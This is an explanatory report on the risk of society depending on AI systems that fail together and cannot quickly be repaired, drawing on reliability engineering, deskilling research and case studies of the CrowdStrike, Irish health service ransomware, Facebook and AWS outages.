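# If AI systems failed together and could not be repaired: dependence, correlated failure and recovery

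## The scenario and what it would take

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in programming, medicine, transport and office work, and most research on its dangers concerns systems that do harm while they run. A smaller body of work concerns the harm that could follow if they stopped working. In this scenario, a civilisation comes to rely on AI for much of its essential work, loses many of its AI systems at once, and can neither repair them quickly nor do the work without them. No such event has happened, but there is evidence on separate parts of the scenario. It comes from outages of computers and power grids, experiments on how AI models fail, studies of what people forget when a machine does their job, and a long tradition of safety engineering research on machines that break down together.

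Kaminov (2026) describes the whole scenario plainly in *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure*, an opinion essay with no data of its own. He calls it an "AI Withdrawal Shock", a rapid fall in what institutions can do once they lose the AI assistance that essential systems have come to need. A hospital still has its equipment but too few staff who are used to making hard decisions unaided, and a company still has its code but too few engineers who understand it. In his account, nothing has to be hostile or faulty beforehand, and people may have stopped paying for alternatives because the AI had worked perfectly for years.

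### Five conditions

An outage turns into a catastrophe of this kind only if five things hold at the same time:

1. Essential work depends on AI. This means work that people cannot go without for long, such as the supply of food, power, water or medical care.
2. Many systems fail together, as robotaxis did in December 2025 and chatbots in September 2026, though on a far larger scale.
3. The fallback fails or is too small. A fallback is whatever does the work while the main system is down: another AI system, a simpler tool, or a person.
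4. People can no longer do the work. They have lost the skill through disuse, or they never learned it because a machine did the task. Both go by the name of deskilling.
5. Repair itself needs what has failed. The engineers who would mend the systems rely on those same systems to find the fault, write the fix or run the factory that makes the parts.

The outcome changes if any one of these conditions is missing. If AI does only work that can wait, an outage costs money and annoys people. If one provider goes down while its rivals keep running, customers switch. If the fallback is large enough, people still have service, though it is slower and worse. If enough people still have the skill, they can take the work back, though they will do it badly at first. If repair crews can manage without AI, the outage will eventually end. People could still die in a hospital or a vehicle during an outage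 that met only some of the conditions, but society would recover.

The conditions about the fallback and about people overlap, since a person can be a fallback. But the fallback condition covers only what is ready on the first day, while the condition about people also covers everyone who might learn or relearn the job in the following weeks.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions would understate the risk, because the conditions don't arise independently. If each had a one in ten chance, multiplying would give one in 100,000. But years of cheap, reliable AI move essential work onto it, make standby staff look like waste, give young people less reason to learn the job, and put the same tools in the hands of the repair crews. Kaminov similarly argues that the more dependable AI becomes, the more irrational any redundancy appears.

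The length of an outage matters as much as its extent. In an outage of a few hours, people mostly postpone things. Shops sell from stock, skilled staff work late, and everyone catches up the next day. Over months, stocks run out, machines break because maintenance was postponed, and tired staff leave. People also have time to retrain and build substitutes, so the outcome depends on whether they can do this faster than supplies, machines and staff are lost. A hospital might be able to cope for a week but not for a year, so Kaminov proposes asking whether an organisation could keep up its essential functions, safely if slowly, without its best AI systems for one week, one month or one year.

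Some work cannot be postponed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial control, distinguishes processes that an operator can simply shut down from those that someone must keep stable, such as an aircraft in the air. For an aircraft, even the first minutes of an outage matter.

### Four ways to lose AI

The length of an outage depends a good deal on how the AI was lost. In a service outage, the models and computers still exist, but users can't reach them because of a fault such as a bad update, a broken network link or a failed login system. Repair means finding the fault and restarting the service.

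In a withdrawal, the systems still work, but a company or government has cut off access for commercial, legal or security reasons. Engineers can't restore access unless someone changes that decision. Kaminov's examples include sanctions that cut whole countries off from the most capable models, so every user in a country loses them on the same day. Users can fall back on a different provider or on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

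A third possibility is silent error, where the systems keep running and give wrong answers. This may be the hardest case for a fallback, because nobody knows to use it. Bainbridge noticed the problem in chemical plants and similar facilities, where an automatic controller that compensates for a developing fault can "camouflage" it until the process is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Safety engineers use a rule of thumb that a fault that arises at a random moment, and is found only by periodic tests, will on average have been there for half the interval between tests, so a yearly test leaves a fault in place for about six months. Checking one AI model against another helps only if they make different mistakes, but different models tend to be wrong on the same inputs, which is called correlated error.

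Physical destruction of hardware or the power supply would take the longest to repair. Restarting systems or reversing a government decision would not help. People would need new machines, and the factories that make them need electricity, parts and skilled staff. An open-weight model saved on a disk would be unusable until people had working hardware and power to run it.

### Why three systems may protect little better than one

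The usual defence against losing a system is to have several. How well this works depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose a hospital can use any of three AI systems, and each is down one per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000001, which is about half a minute a year.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail from one shared cause, so that having several gives little protection. The standard way to put a number on it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call perhaps the most common approach across industries. The analyst splits each system's failures into an independent part and a shared part.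 Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each of *n* systems is down with probability *p*, the probability that all are down is roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

With *p* at 0.01, three systems and a tenth of failures shared, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The second is 0.009 cubed, or about 0.0000007, which is negligible. The total is about 0.001, a thousand times the figure for independent systems. The expected time with all three systems down rises from half a minute a year to nearly nine hours.

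Adding a fourth system, or a tenth, hardly changes the result, because the number of systems appears only in the term that was already negligible. Making each system more reliable widens the gap between this result and the estimate that assumes independence. If each system is down only one time in a thousand, the chance that all three are down together is one in a billion if failures are independent, but about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times higher, if a tenth of failures are shared. Reducing β from a tenth to a hundredth, on the other hand, cuts the original figure of 0.001 to about 0.0001.

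A tenth is on the high side for industrial equipment. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. For a first rough screening of nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggested 0.1 as a presumably conservative figure. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives values from 0.001 for the best marks in every category to 0.30 for the worst. These numbers rest heavily on judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist seem somewhat arbitrary and are not explained.

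None of these values comes from AI models, so the tenth is only an illustration. The way engineers look for shared causes does carry over. They separate the root cause, such as a design error, from the coupling factor, which is whatever the systems share that exposes them all to that cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's list of coupling factors includes the same hardware, software, location, procedures and maintenance staff. Several of these could easily apply to AI services from competing companies, which may rent space in the same data centres or buy the same chips. The IAEA generally treats fully diverse components as safe from common-cause failure, but warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. That warning would apply to two chatbots with different names and the same cloud provider.

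Software makes correlated failure worse in one respect, because two copies of a program will fail on the same input every time they receive it, whereas two pumps of the same model wear out at different times. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor model to software in digital control systems for this sort of reason, and emphasizes identifying which attributes of the software couple the redundant components.

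*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI systems can fail together. First, hundreds of applications can rely on a single model, so that its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. This is algorithmic monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on one model or on models that share components. Second, separate models can fail together because their developers trained them on similar data or built them to similar designs. In the formula, applications that share a model have a β near one for any fault in that model. How high β is for separate models is an open question that experiments can partly answer.

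The formula has limits even with a good value of β. Using it means assuming that a shared cause brings down every system, when it might bring down only two of three. It also gives only the share of time lost, not whether that time is lost in short outages or one long one. A probability of 0.001 could mean nine hours every year, which a hospital can plan for, or one unbroken year in every thousand, which is a different problem.

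### The idea before AI, and since

E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is the oldest well-known version of the scenario. People live underground in separate cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, light, music and conversation. All five conditions hold in the story. The fallback is lost first, when the respirators that let people visit the surface are abolished. Most people approve, because refined people don't want to go there. The engineers who understood the whole Machine have died, leaving full directions, and each of their successors has mastered only a portion. Then small faults appear, such as gasping noises in the music and stinking bath water. People complain at first, then get used to them and stop. When beds fail to appear throughout the world, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The inhabitants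 of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works.

Forster's story is not evidence, and it has only one Machine, so the question of shared causes never comes up. But it clearly shows the order of events, in which people lose the means of doing without the Machine because it works, long before it fails.

Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion from the study of real control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators, above all taking over when something goes wrong. To take over, operators need practised physical skills, enough knowledge of the process to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault, and a current picture of what the plant is doing. Automation weakens all three. Physical skills decline without use. Knowledge of the process develops only through use and feedback, and people don't retain classroom teaching without practice.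 The picture of the plant's current state takes time to build, which is why operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Because operators take over when the plant is already malfunctioning, they need more skill than usual, but automation is likely to have left them with less.

Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her time, and she also reported some concern that the plants relied on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. By this argument, a society can look safe for twenty years after automating a job, because the people who used to do it are still around.

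She recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, but acknowledged that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. These remedies also cost money, and she ended with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the greatest spending on human training. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) took the argument beyond the control room and looked for the same ironies in case studies from three fields where technology plays a critical role. The idea of deliberate practice has come back with AI. In *Cultivating Human Agency*, a collection of experts' essays from Imagining the Digital Future, the management professor Alf Rehn recommends "craft zones" where people work without automation to keep their skill. There is now some early evidence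 from medicine and programming on whether people lose the skills they hand over to AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that anyone would pay for such practice. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, people lose that influence, and those who resist are at a competitive disadvantage. A firm that insists on close human oversight, for example, falls behind one that does not. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", which is directly relevant to this scenario. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in the human skill, even before any machine can do the job. A society may therefore have stopped training operators some years before the automation arrives, whereas on Bainbridge's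 account it still has experienced ones at that point.

However, the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues fear is a permanent loss of human influence, which requires the AI to keep working. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. The outage scenario begins the same way but drops that assumption. It also reverses part of the argument, because a society that lost its AI would urgently need human labour again, and people would regain bargaining power when many of them could no longer do the work.

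### Measuring dependence

It is hard to tell whether the world in late 2026 is anywhere near these conditions from the figures people usually quote, such as how many people use AI, what share of firms have adopted it and what share of new code it writes. These figures measure use rather than dependence. Someone who consults a chatbot daily may manage perfectly well without it, and a firm that counts as an adopter may use AI to run a power station or only to write a newsletter. The share of new code is the most relevant of the three, since somebody will have to maintain that code, but it leaves out the more important number, which is how many of a firm's remaining programmers could understand and repair the code without AI. A company where AI writes nearly all the code may have kept more of these programmers than one where it writes half.

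Broad economic figures suggest that people were still doing most of the work when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025. They put labour's share of US output at around 60% and remark that it has been stable for over a century. If AI had taken over most essential work, that share ought to have fallen. But the share doesn't measure how much workers depend on AI. A doctor who could no longer make a diagnosis without AI would draw the same salary as one who could.

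Regulators have not measured inability either. The European Union's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. User numbers and computing power are easy to count. But as Hacker and colleagues object, a threshold of computing power can cover a huge model that few institutions rely on and miss a small AI system deep inside critical infrastructure, which is the greater concern for this report.

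Measuring dependence directly would require switching the AI off. Kaminov wants hospitals, utilities, banks and governments to hold exercises in which they work without their strongest AI tools, and wants critical sectors to report which functions they can no longer perform without them. He has no results from such exercises. Until organisations run them and publish what happened, the nearest substitute is evidence from unplanned failures.

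Four questions make those cases comparable, including the ones that involve no AI: what failed together, what people fell back on, what repair needed, and how long it took. The answer about repair needs the most caution, because a repair that needed only a few trained people and a working telephone might have gone very differently if either had been missing. Forster's story is the worst case. Everything connected to one power station failed, people fell back on prayer, and the repair, which needed the Mending Apparatus, never happened.

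## Machines that had to be repaired by hand: CrowdStrike in 2024, Ireland's health service in 2021

In July 2024 a faulty software update crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and in May 2021 a criminal attack left Ireland's public health service without any of its computer systems. No AI system failed in either case. Both are still relevant to part of the scenario, because people had to repair the machines one by one even after they had a remedy. After the faulty update, they had a remedy within hours but took about ten days to apply it. In Ireland they had one within a week, and applying it took more than four months.

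### One value too few

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells security software to large organisations. Its Falcon sensor is a program that runs on each of a customer's computers and checks for signs of an attack. Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike sends out new detection rules in small data files called channel files. The sensor reads the rules as data, so CrowdStrike can add rules without releasing a new version of the program.

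CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company introduced a new type of rule for catching attackers who abuse the mechanisms that Windows programs use to exchange data. The type's definition listed 21 input fields, the facts about an event that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

Nobody noticed the missing value for five months because every rule of the new type had a wildcard, a pattern that accepts anything, in its 21st field. The sensor therefore never had to look the value up. The developers' automated tests ran 12 fixed cases, all with that wildcard. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, the updates sent to customers in April also worked as intended.

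On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A checking program called the Content Validator let the file through because its developers had assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. The sensor supplied a list of only 20, so when it applied the rule, it read memory beyond the end of the list. A check on the list's length would have prevented this, and CrowdStrike added one six days later. The company's apparently separate safeguards of tests, a validator and months of trouble-free use all failed to reveal the fault, because nobody had yet run a rule that used the last field.

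An error like this usually closes only the program it occurs in, but part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where reading invalid memory can crash the whole computer. Windows also loads that part early in start-up so it can catch malicious software that launches before ordinary programs. The faulty file stayed on the disk after the crash, so each time the computer restarted, the sensor read it and crashed the computer again.

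CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file quickly. *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an unsigned reconstruction of the event, puts the start of the crashes at 04:09 UTC and the release of the corrected file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The correction spared computers that had not yet received the faulty file but did little for those already crashing, because a computer that can't finish starting up can't download a correction. Someone had to start each of these computers in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that leaves out most added software, then delete the faulty file and restart.

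### The repair, and why Delta took so long

Most reports of the damage go back to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), a blog post from the day after the crash. Doan and Day (2024) reported Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected machines in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*. CRN's *Microsoft: CrowdStrike Update Caused Outage For 8.5 Million Windows Devices* quotes Microsoft's explanation that such a small share of Windows devices could cause so much disruption because the businesses that use CrowdStrike run many critical services.

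Experts told ABC News (2024) that each computer needed a manual fix. Many had disks encrypted with BitLocker, a Windows feature, so technicians needed a different recovery key for each machine before they could delete the faulty file. If a company stored its keys on a server that had also crashed, technicians had to restore that server first. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that there might be a way to avoid needing the keys, and that Microsoft had assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers.

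None of this work was difficult, but there was a lot of it. If each fix takes 15 minutes, including the walk to the next machine, 40,000 machines take 10,000 hours, which is a full working week for 250 people. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers had many systems back within hours, and that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

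The fault's effects varied widely among US airlines. Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and had relatively few cancellations (Fortune, 2024). American Airlines was disrupted but had largely recovered by the same evening, with 51 mainline cancellations the next day, according to Travel Industry News. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, compared with nearly 1,500 at United, and its chief executive put the cost at $500 million, according to Fortune (2024). On the Monday, three days after the crash, Delta was still cancelling almost 30% of its flights. It returned to normal on Thursday 25 July, which Fortune (2024) described as four full days after most other major carriers had nearly recovered.

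According to PhocusWire, Delta said it had to physically reset 40,000 servers, more than any other airline. It also said that 60% of its most important applications, including the redundant backup systems, ran on Windows. Running the backups on Windows too exposed them to common-cause failure.

Delta's chief executive said that losing a program that tracks its crews slowed the airline most. An airline can't send out a plane without knowing where to find a rested pilot and enough cabin staff, and every cancelled flight leaves a crew somewhere other than where the schedule has them. AviationPros' *Why Delta Was Hit So Hard by the Global IT Outage* describes how this makes it much harder to restart cleanly. Bainbridge's plant operators needed a current picture of the process before they could take over, and Delta had lost its picture of where its crews were. Repairing the servers did not restore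 it, because the crews had moved in the meantime. Delta also couldn't easily move passengers to its other flights, because it had sold more than 90% of its seats for that weekend.

Microsoft disputed this account and accused Delta of deflecting responsibility. Both companies had money and reputation at stake, so neither is neutral. But the same update hit American, which recovered in a day, so the update alone can't explain why Delta took five. The difference must come from how Delta had set up its systems or how it ran its recovery.

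CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines and checking for crashes before continuing. Customers can also choose when they receive the rules. A staged release limits how many machines receive a faulty file before somebody notices, though it doesn't correct the file. In the beta-factor model, this lowers the fraction of failures that all the machines share. It is probably the cheapest protection against this kind of outage, but it works only for faults that appear quickly. The February mismatch would have passed every stage until someone wrote a rule that exposed it.

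### Ireland loses its hospital computers

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides all of Ireland's public health services. It has 54 acute hospitals, about 4,000 locations and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. After the attack, its board commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) draws on 81 interviews and more than 2,500 documents and other records, and is the fullest public account.

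On 18 March 2021 an HSE employee opened an infected Excel file sent by email. Over the next eight weeks the attackers moved from that computer into HSE servers and seven hospitals. They met few obstacles because the HSE had left its national network largely undivided so that staff could reach applications easily. In common-cause analysis terms, the network was the coupling factor. Antivirus software on the first computer detected two well-known attack tools at the end of March, but it was set to monitor only, so it didn't block them. At about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May the attackers ran Conti, ransomware that encrypts files so that their owners can't read them without a key, and then demanded payment.

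HSE managers told PwC that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of their IT environment. The HSE switched off the rest to stop the attack from spreading, so staff lost access to all of it that morning, including patient records, laboratory systems, payroll, email and networked telephones. A service with links to the national systems could go down without being infected itself. O'Grady's abstract *Cyber Attack on Irish Health Service ICT System 2021 and Impact on Newborn Screening Service* describes one such service, the laboratory that tests newborns' blood.

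The attack did not affect the ambulance service, and the online system for Covid vaccinations, which ran in the cloud, was offline for only a few hours. Private hospitals kept working. The Department of Health, which is outside the HSE, received a warning the day before and installed monitoring software in time to block the ransomware on nearly all its systems.

### Four months on paper

On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced cancellations, though emergency care continued. Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. For a blood test, someone filled in a form by hand and carried it to the laboratory, where staff typed in the details, and the result came back the same way. Staff communicated by mobile phone, by fax and in person. One hospital had no list of its own appointments and could deal only with patients who arrived with their letters. One surgeon rang a family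 doctor looking for a patient who had already had the operation.

The HSE's plans covered only short interruptions, such as an upgrade to the maternity records. Some departments kept a backup of basic patient data from the last 7 to 15 days, which would have been enough for a weekend but was useless within a few weeks. The HSE also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its repair teams had to draw one up while the hospitals waited.

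The damage to each service depended mostly on how far it had replaced paper with computers. PwC concluded that the services best able to carry on were arguably those still using paper records. Radiotherapy had given up paper, and treatment stopped at all five public centres. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) gives a first-hand account. A radiotherapy machine needs a treatment plan from a computer system, and staff cannot deliver the radiation by hand. The centres could not even tell which patients were in the middle of treatment. They appealed through the national media for patients to ring in, asked them how many sessions they had had, and searched the confidential waste bins for discarded notes.

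Radiotherapy was interrupted for 513 patients, and some tumours are harder to cure if treatment takes longer than planned. The most urgent patients in the Dublin network waited one to three working days. In Cork the median gap for that group was six working days, and the longest was 17. Private hospitals took emergency cases. All five public centres were treating patients again by 30 May, and staff made up for the gaps with six-day weeks and often an extra session. Chemotherapy was disrupted much less because Ireland had not yet introduced electronic prescribing for it nationally. Urgent cancer surgery went ahead as planned.

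*A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) is based on focus groups with 36 health workers, held four to five months after the attack. Many staff had never recorded anything on paper because they had always worked with computers, so more experienced colleagues had to train them to use the paper system. Radiologists returned to printing on film. One participant, describing how clinicians reconstructed very high radiotherapy doses, said "we literally had only our memories to rely on". Some staff worked more than 16 hours a day. Participants felt that the attack was more stressful than the whole pandemic.

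The HSE knows little about how the outage affected patients. Moore and colleagues found no evidence that care in the immediate aftermath harmed anyone, but PwC noted that there was little data, partly because staff had yet to enter a backlog of paper records and partly because the pandemic was disrupting care at the same time. Without its computers, the HSE also lost its usual means of counting errors. The measurable effects were interrupted treatments, cancellations and lost work. One participant estimated that digital productivity was still down 30% months later, but the study was small, and two of its eight groups had only two members.

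Evidence from other countries suggests that the attack in Ireland may have harmed patients. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, including Ireland. In one of these studies, Neprash and colleagues found that deaths in American hospitals rose by 34% to 38% while ransomware had systems down. They estimated that such attacks killed 69 to 76 patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, between 2016 and 2021. The review identifies patients with strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries as especially vulnerable, because a delay of minutes can be decisive for them. Ireland may have avoided such deaths by keeping emergency care running and postponing most other care, but nobody has shown that it did.

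### A free key, and still four months

The HSE and the government refused on the first day to pay a ransom. On 20 May, six days after the attack, the attackers posted a link to the decryption tool anyway. The HSE's security contractor confirmed on the 21st that the tool worked and built a more stable version. PwC calls the tool's release a mitigating factor, which seems an understatement. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, so without the tool it would very probably have lost data permanently and taken considerably longer to recover. PwC could not say whether a full recovery would have been possible without it.

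But the key only unlocked files. Repair teams also had to clean every machine and show that it met a set of security requirements before it could rejoin the network, or the attackers might have got back in. The HSE had about 350 IT staff for its 70,000 devices, or 200 devices each. PwC's figures show how the work went:

| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications restored | Community care applications restored | Business applications restored |
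|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% | 40% | 64% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% | 94% | 79% |
| Three months | 100% | 95% | 98% | 91% |

By 21 September the HSE had recovered 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General counts 130 days from detection to restoration, compared with an average of 70 for such incidents (*Financial impact of cyber security attack*, 2022). Full recovery took a little longer. Radiotherapy staff waited four months for reliable access to stored scans and five for remote access, and the summer's paper records still had to be entered into the computers.

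### If the staff had never worked on paper

Finding the remedy took up little of either outage. CrowdStrike had a corrected file in little more than an hour, and the HSE had a working decryption key in a week. After the CrowdStrike failure, the speed of repair depended on how many technicians a company had and how quickly they could get to each machine with the right recovery key. Most companies had to get by for only a few days, which airlines did mainly by cancelling flights. Ireland's hospitals couldn't cancel everything for four months, so they depended much more on their fallback, which was paper and the people who knew how to use it.

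No study has tested what would happen in a hospital where nobody had ever worked on paper, so any answer is an inference. Ireland's hospitals were partly in this situation, because many staff were learning to work on paper during the emergency. They had colleagues who could teach them, but those colleagues will eventually retire.

The new staff could still write things down, but they would not know the small rules that make a paper system safe, such as what a chart has to contain, how to label a sample so that the result reaches the right patient, and who checks a dose. They could probably work these out within weeks, as some Irish departments had to, but they would make mistakes with patients in the meantime. This suggests a worse first month rather than a collapse. A hospital could avoid much of the problem cheaply by keeping printed forms and holding an occasional practice day.

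Losing AI could be harder to cope with than the Irish outage, because the Irish computers mainly stored and carried information. Doctors still decided what was wrong with a patient, and staff could record and share those decisions on paper. If an AI system had been reading the scans or choosing the drugs, paper could not have replaced that work. Radiotherapy is the closest Irish parallel, because the computers did something that staff could not do by hand, and treatment stopped until the systems came back or patients went elsewhere. Whether doctors could take over diagnosis from a failed AI system would depend on whether they had kept the skill, which studies of colonoscopy have begun to measure.

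People repaired the machines in both cases, and neither failure became a catastrophe, which counts against a pessimistic reading. But they had a great deal to work with. After the CrowdStrike crash, the hardware was undamaged, the electricity and telephones worked, and more than 99% of Windows machines were still running. The company's engineers also understood their own code well enough to correct it before most Americans were awake. Ireland was lucky to have the decryption key. It also had mobile phones, private hospitals with working radiotherapy machines, older staff who remembered how to work on paper, and an army to help organise the response.

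Much of this help came from organisations the failure had not affected. Ireland could hire specialists from international security firms because no other country's health service was down that week. If ten had been down, they would have competed for the same people, and Ireland's recovery might have taken much longer than 130 days. CrowdStrike's customers had a mild version of this problem, since thousands of organisations needed technicians on the same Friday. In both cases, the repairers could do most of their work without the machines they were repairing, which is not true of every system.

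## Restarting systems that depend on one another: Amazon's cloud and the Iberian grid in 2025

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's engineers had to repair the company's network without many of their usual tools, because the same failure had broken those too. Facebook, now called Meta, connects its data centres through a private long-distance network called the backbone. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it disconnected every data centre. A program that audits such commands failed to stop it because of a bug.

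A second failure followed within moments. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses of servers. Facebook had set these sites to stop advertising their own addresses to the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres, since that probably meant the site had a bad connection. With the backbone down, every site lost contact and stopped advertising its addresses. The DNS servers still worked, but nobody could find them, and many of Facebook's internal repair tools needed DNS.

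The engineers had also lost remote access to the data centres, including the separate "out-of-band" connection meant for emergencies, so the company sent people to the buildings. This took time because Facebook had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to alter, even for someone on site. Its services were running again by the next day.

This is circular dependence in repair, where engineers need system A to restart system B and B to restart A. They can check for it by drawing an arrow from each system to everything it needs to start. If the arrows never form a loop, engineers can start the systems that need nothing, then the systems that depend on those. If there is a loop, no starting order works, and someone has to bring in help from outside it. At Facebook, that help was engineers who could travel to the buildings.

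Dependency loops are easy to create without noticing. A repair tool can use the network it is supposed to repair without causing harm while everything is running, and years may pass before anyone has to start both from nothing. Some CrowdStrike customers had a small loop of this kind because they had stored their recovery keys on a server that crashed. A loop can also run through several companies, none of which knows about all of it.

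### How Amazon's automation emptied an address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, databases and other services to companies from groups of data centres called regions. Many of its own services rely on DynamoDB, one of its databases. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. This is the company's own account, but it is detailed, and the company admits a good deal in it.

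The database sits behind a large and constantly changing set of load balancers, machines that distribute incoming traffic. AWS uses two programs to keep their current addresses in the database's DNS record. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which load balancers to use, and the Enactor puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate zones of the region, so that two would still work if one zone failed.

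The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only if events happen in a particular order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it to a list of addresses. It was unusually slow, because it had to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of these to the whole list.
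3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. This removed every address from the record.

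The deletion also left the stored data inconsistent, which stopped all three Enactors from applying any later plan. The automation could not undo the fault it had caused, so AWS's operators had to correct the record by hand. AWS had given the Enactor few dependencies "to allow for system recovery in any scenario", which would have helped if some other system had failed.

Running three Enactors protected AWS against losing a zone, but it also made this fault possible, since a single Enactor would have had no other copy to race against. The three were in separate locations but ran the same program and updated the same record, which are both coupling factors.

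The engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to the DNS record. By 1:15 a.m. they had temporary fixes in place, which let some internal services connect again and repaired internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored the full record by 2:25, and customers could reach the database again by 2:40, less than three hours after the original fault began.

### Eleven more hours to launch servers normally

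AWS also rents out virtual servers through its EC2 service. Servers already running kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the database came back.

A management program holds a lease on each physical machine that hosts virtual servers, and it must check each machine every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks use DynamoDB, so they failed during the database outage and the leases gradually ran out. EC2 will not start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease.

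When the database returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back in the queue. AWS doesn't give the numbers, but suppose the program could handle 1,000 requests a minute and each request expired after five minutes. If 100,000 machines needed leases at once, only the first 5,000 would get one in time. The other 95,000 requests would expire and rejoin the queue, and the program could end up spending all its time on expired requests. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Nothing was broken any longer, but the system could not recover unless someone reduced the load.

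AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, the engineers began limiting incoming requests at 4:14 a.m. and restarting selected copies of the management program. The restarts emptied those copies' queues, and every machine had a lease by 5:28 a.m. But another program then had a backlog of network settings to send out, so many new servers started without a working network connection. That backlog cleared at 10:36 a.m., and the engineers lifted the last limits on requests at 1:50 p.m.

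Other automatic safeguards made matters worse in the meantime. AWS's load balancers regularly check the health of the machines behind them and take failed ones out of service. New servers whose network settings had not arrived failed some checks and passed others, so the system kept removing and restoring them. The extra work slowed the checks and triggered automatic failover, which shifts work from a failed system to a fallback. This took healthy machines out of service too. Engineers restored this capacity at 9:36 by switching off the failover. Redshift, a service for analysing data, automatically replaces machines whose login credentials have expired, but no replacements could start. AWS restored the last of the affected Redshift systems at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

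These safeguards make sense when one machine fails and a spare is available. On 20 October there were few spares, so removing a machine that might be faulty often just left fewer machines.

Customers' main fallback was another region. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, though changes were slow to reach or leave Northern Virginia. But some customers had trouble logging in to the management console in other regions, which they might have used to move their work. AWS's support system switched to another region as intended, but a program that supplies account details then returned incorrect data, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the support system to bypass this program if it failed to respond, but not if it returned incorrect data, so switching regions did not keep support available to those customers.

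The outage reached well beyond Amazon, disabling the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), which summarises the analytics company Ookla's study of fault reports from the public, cites the outage as an example of a cloud failure that users of AI services quickly notice.

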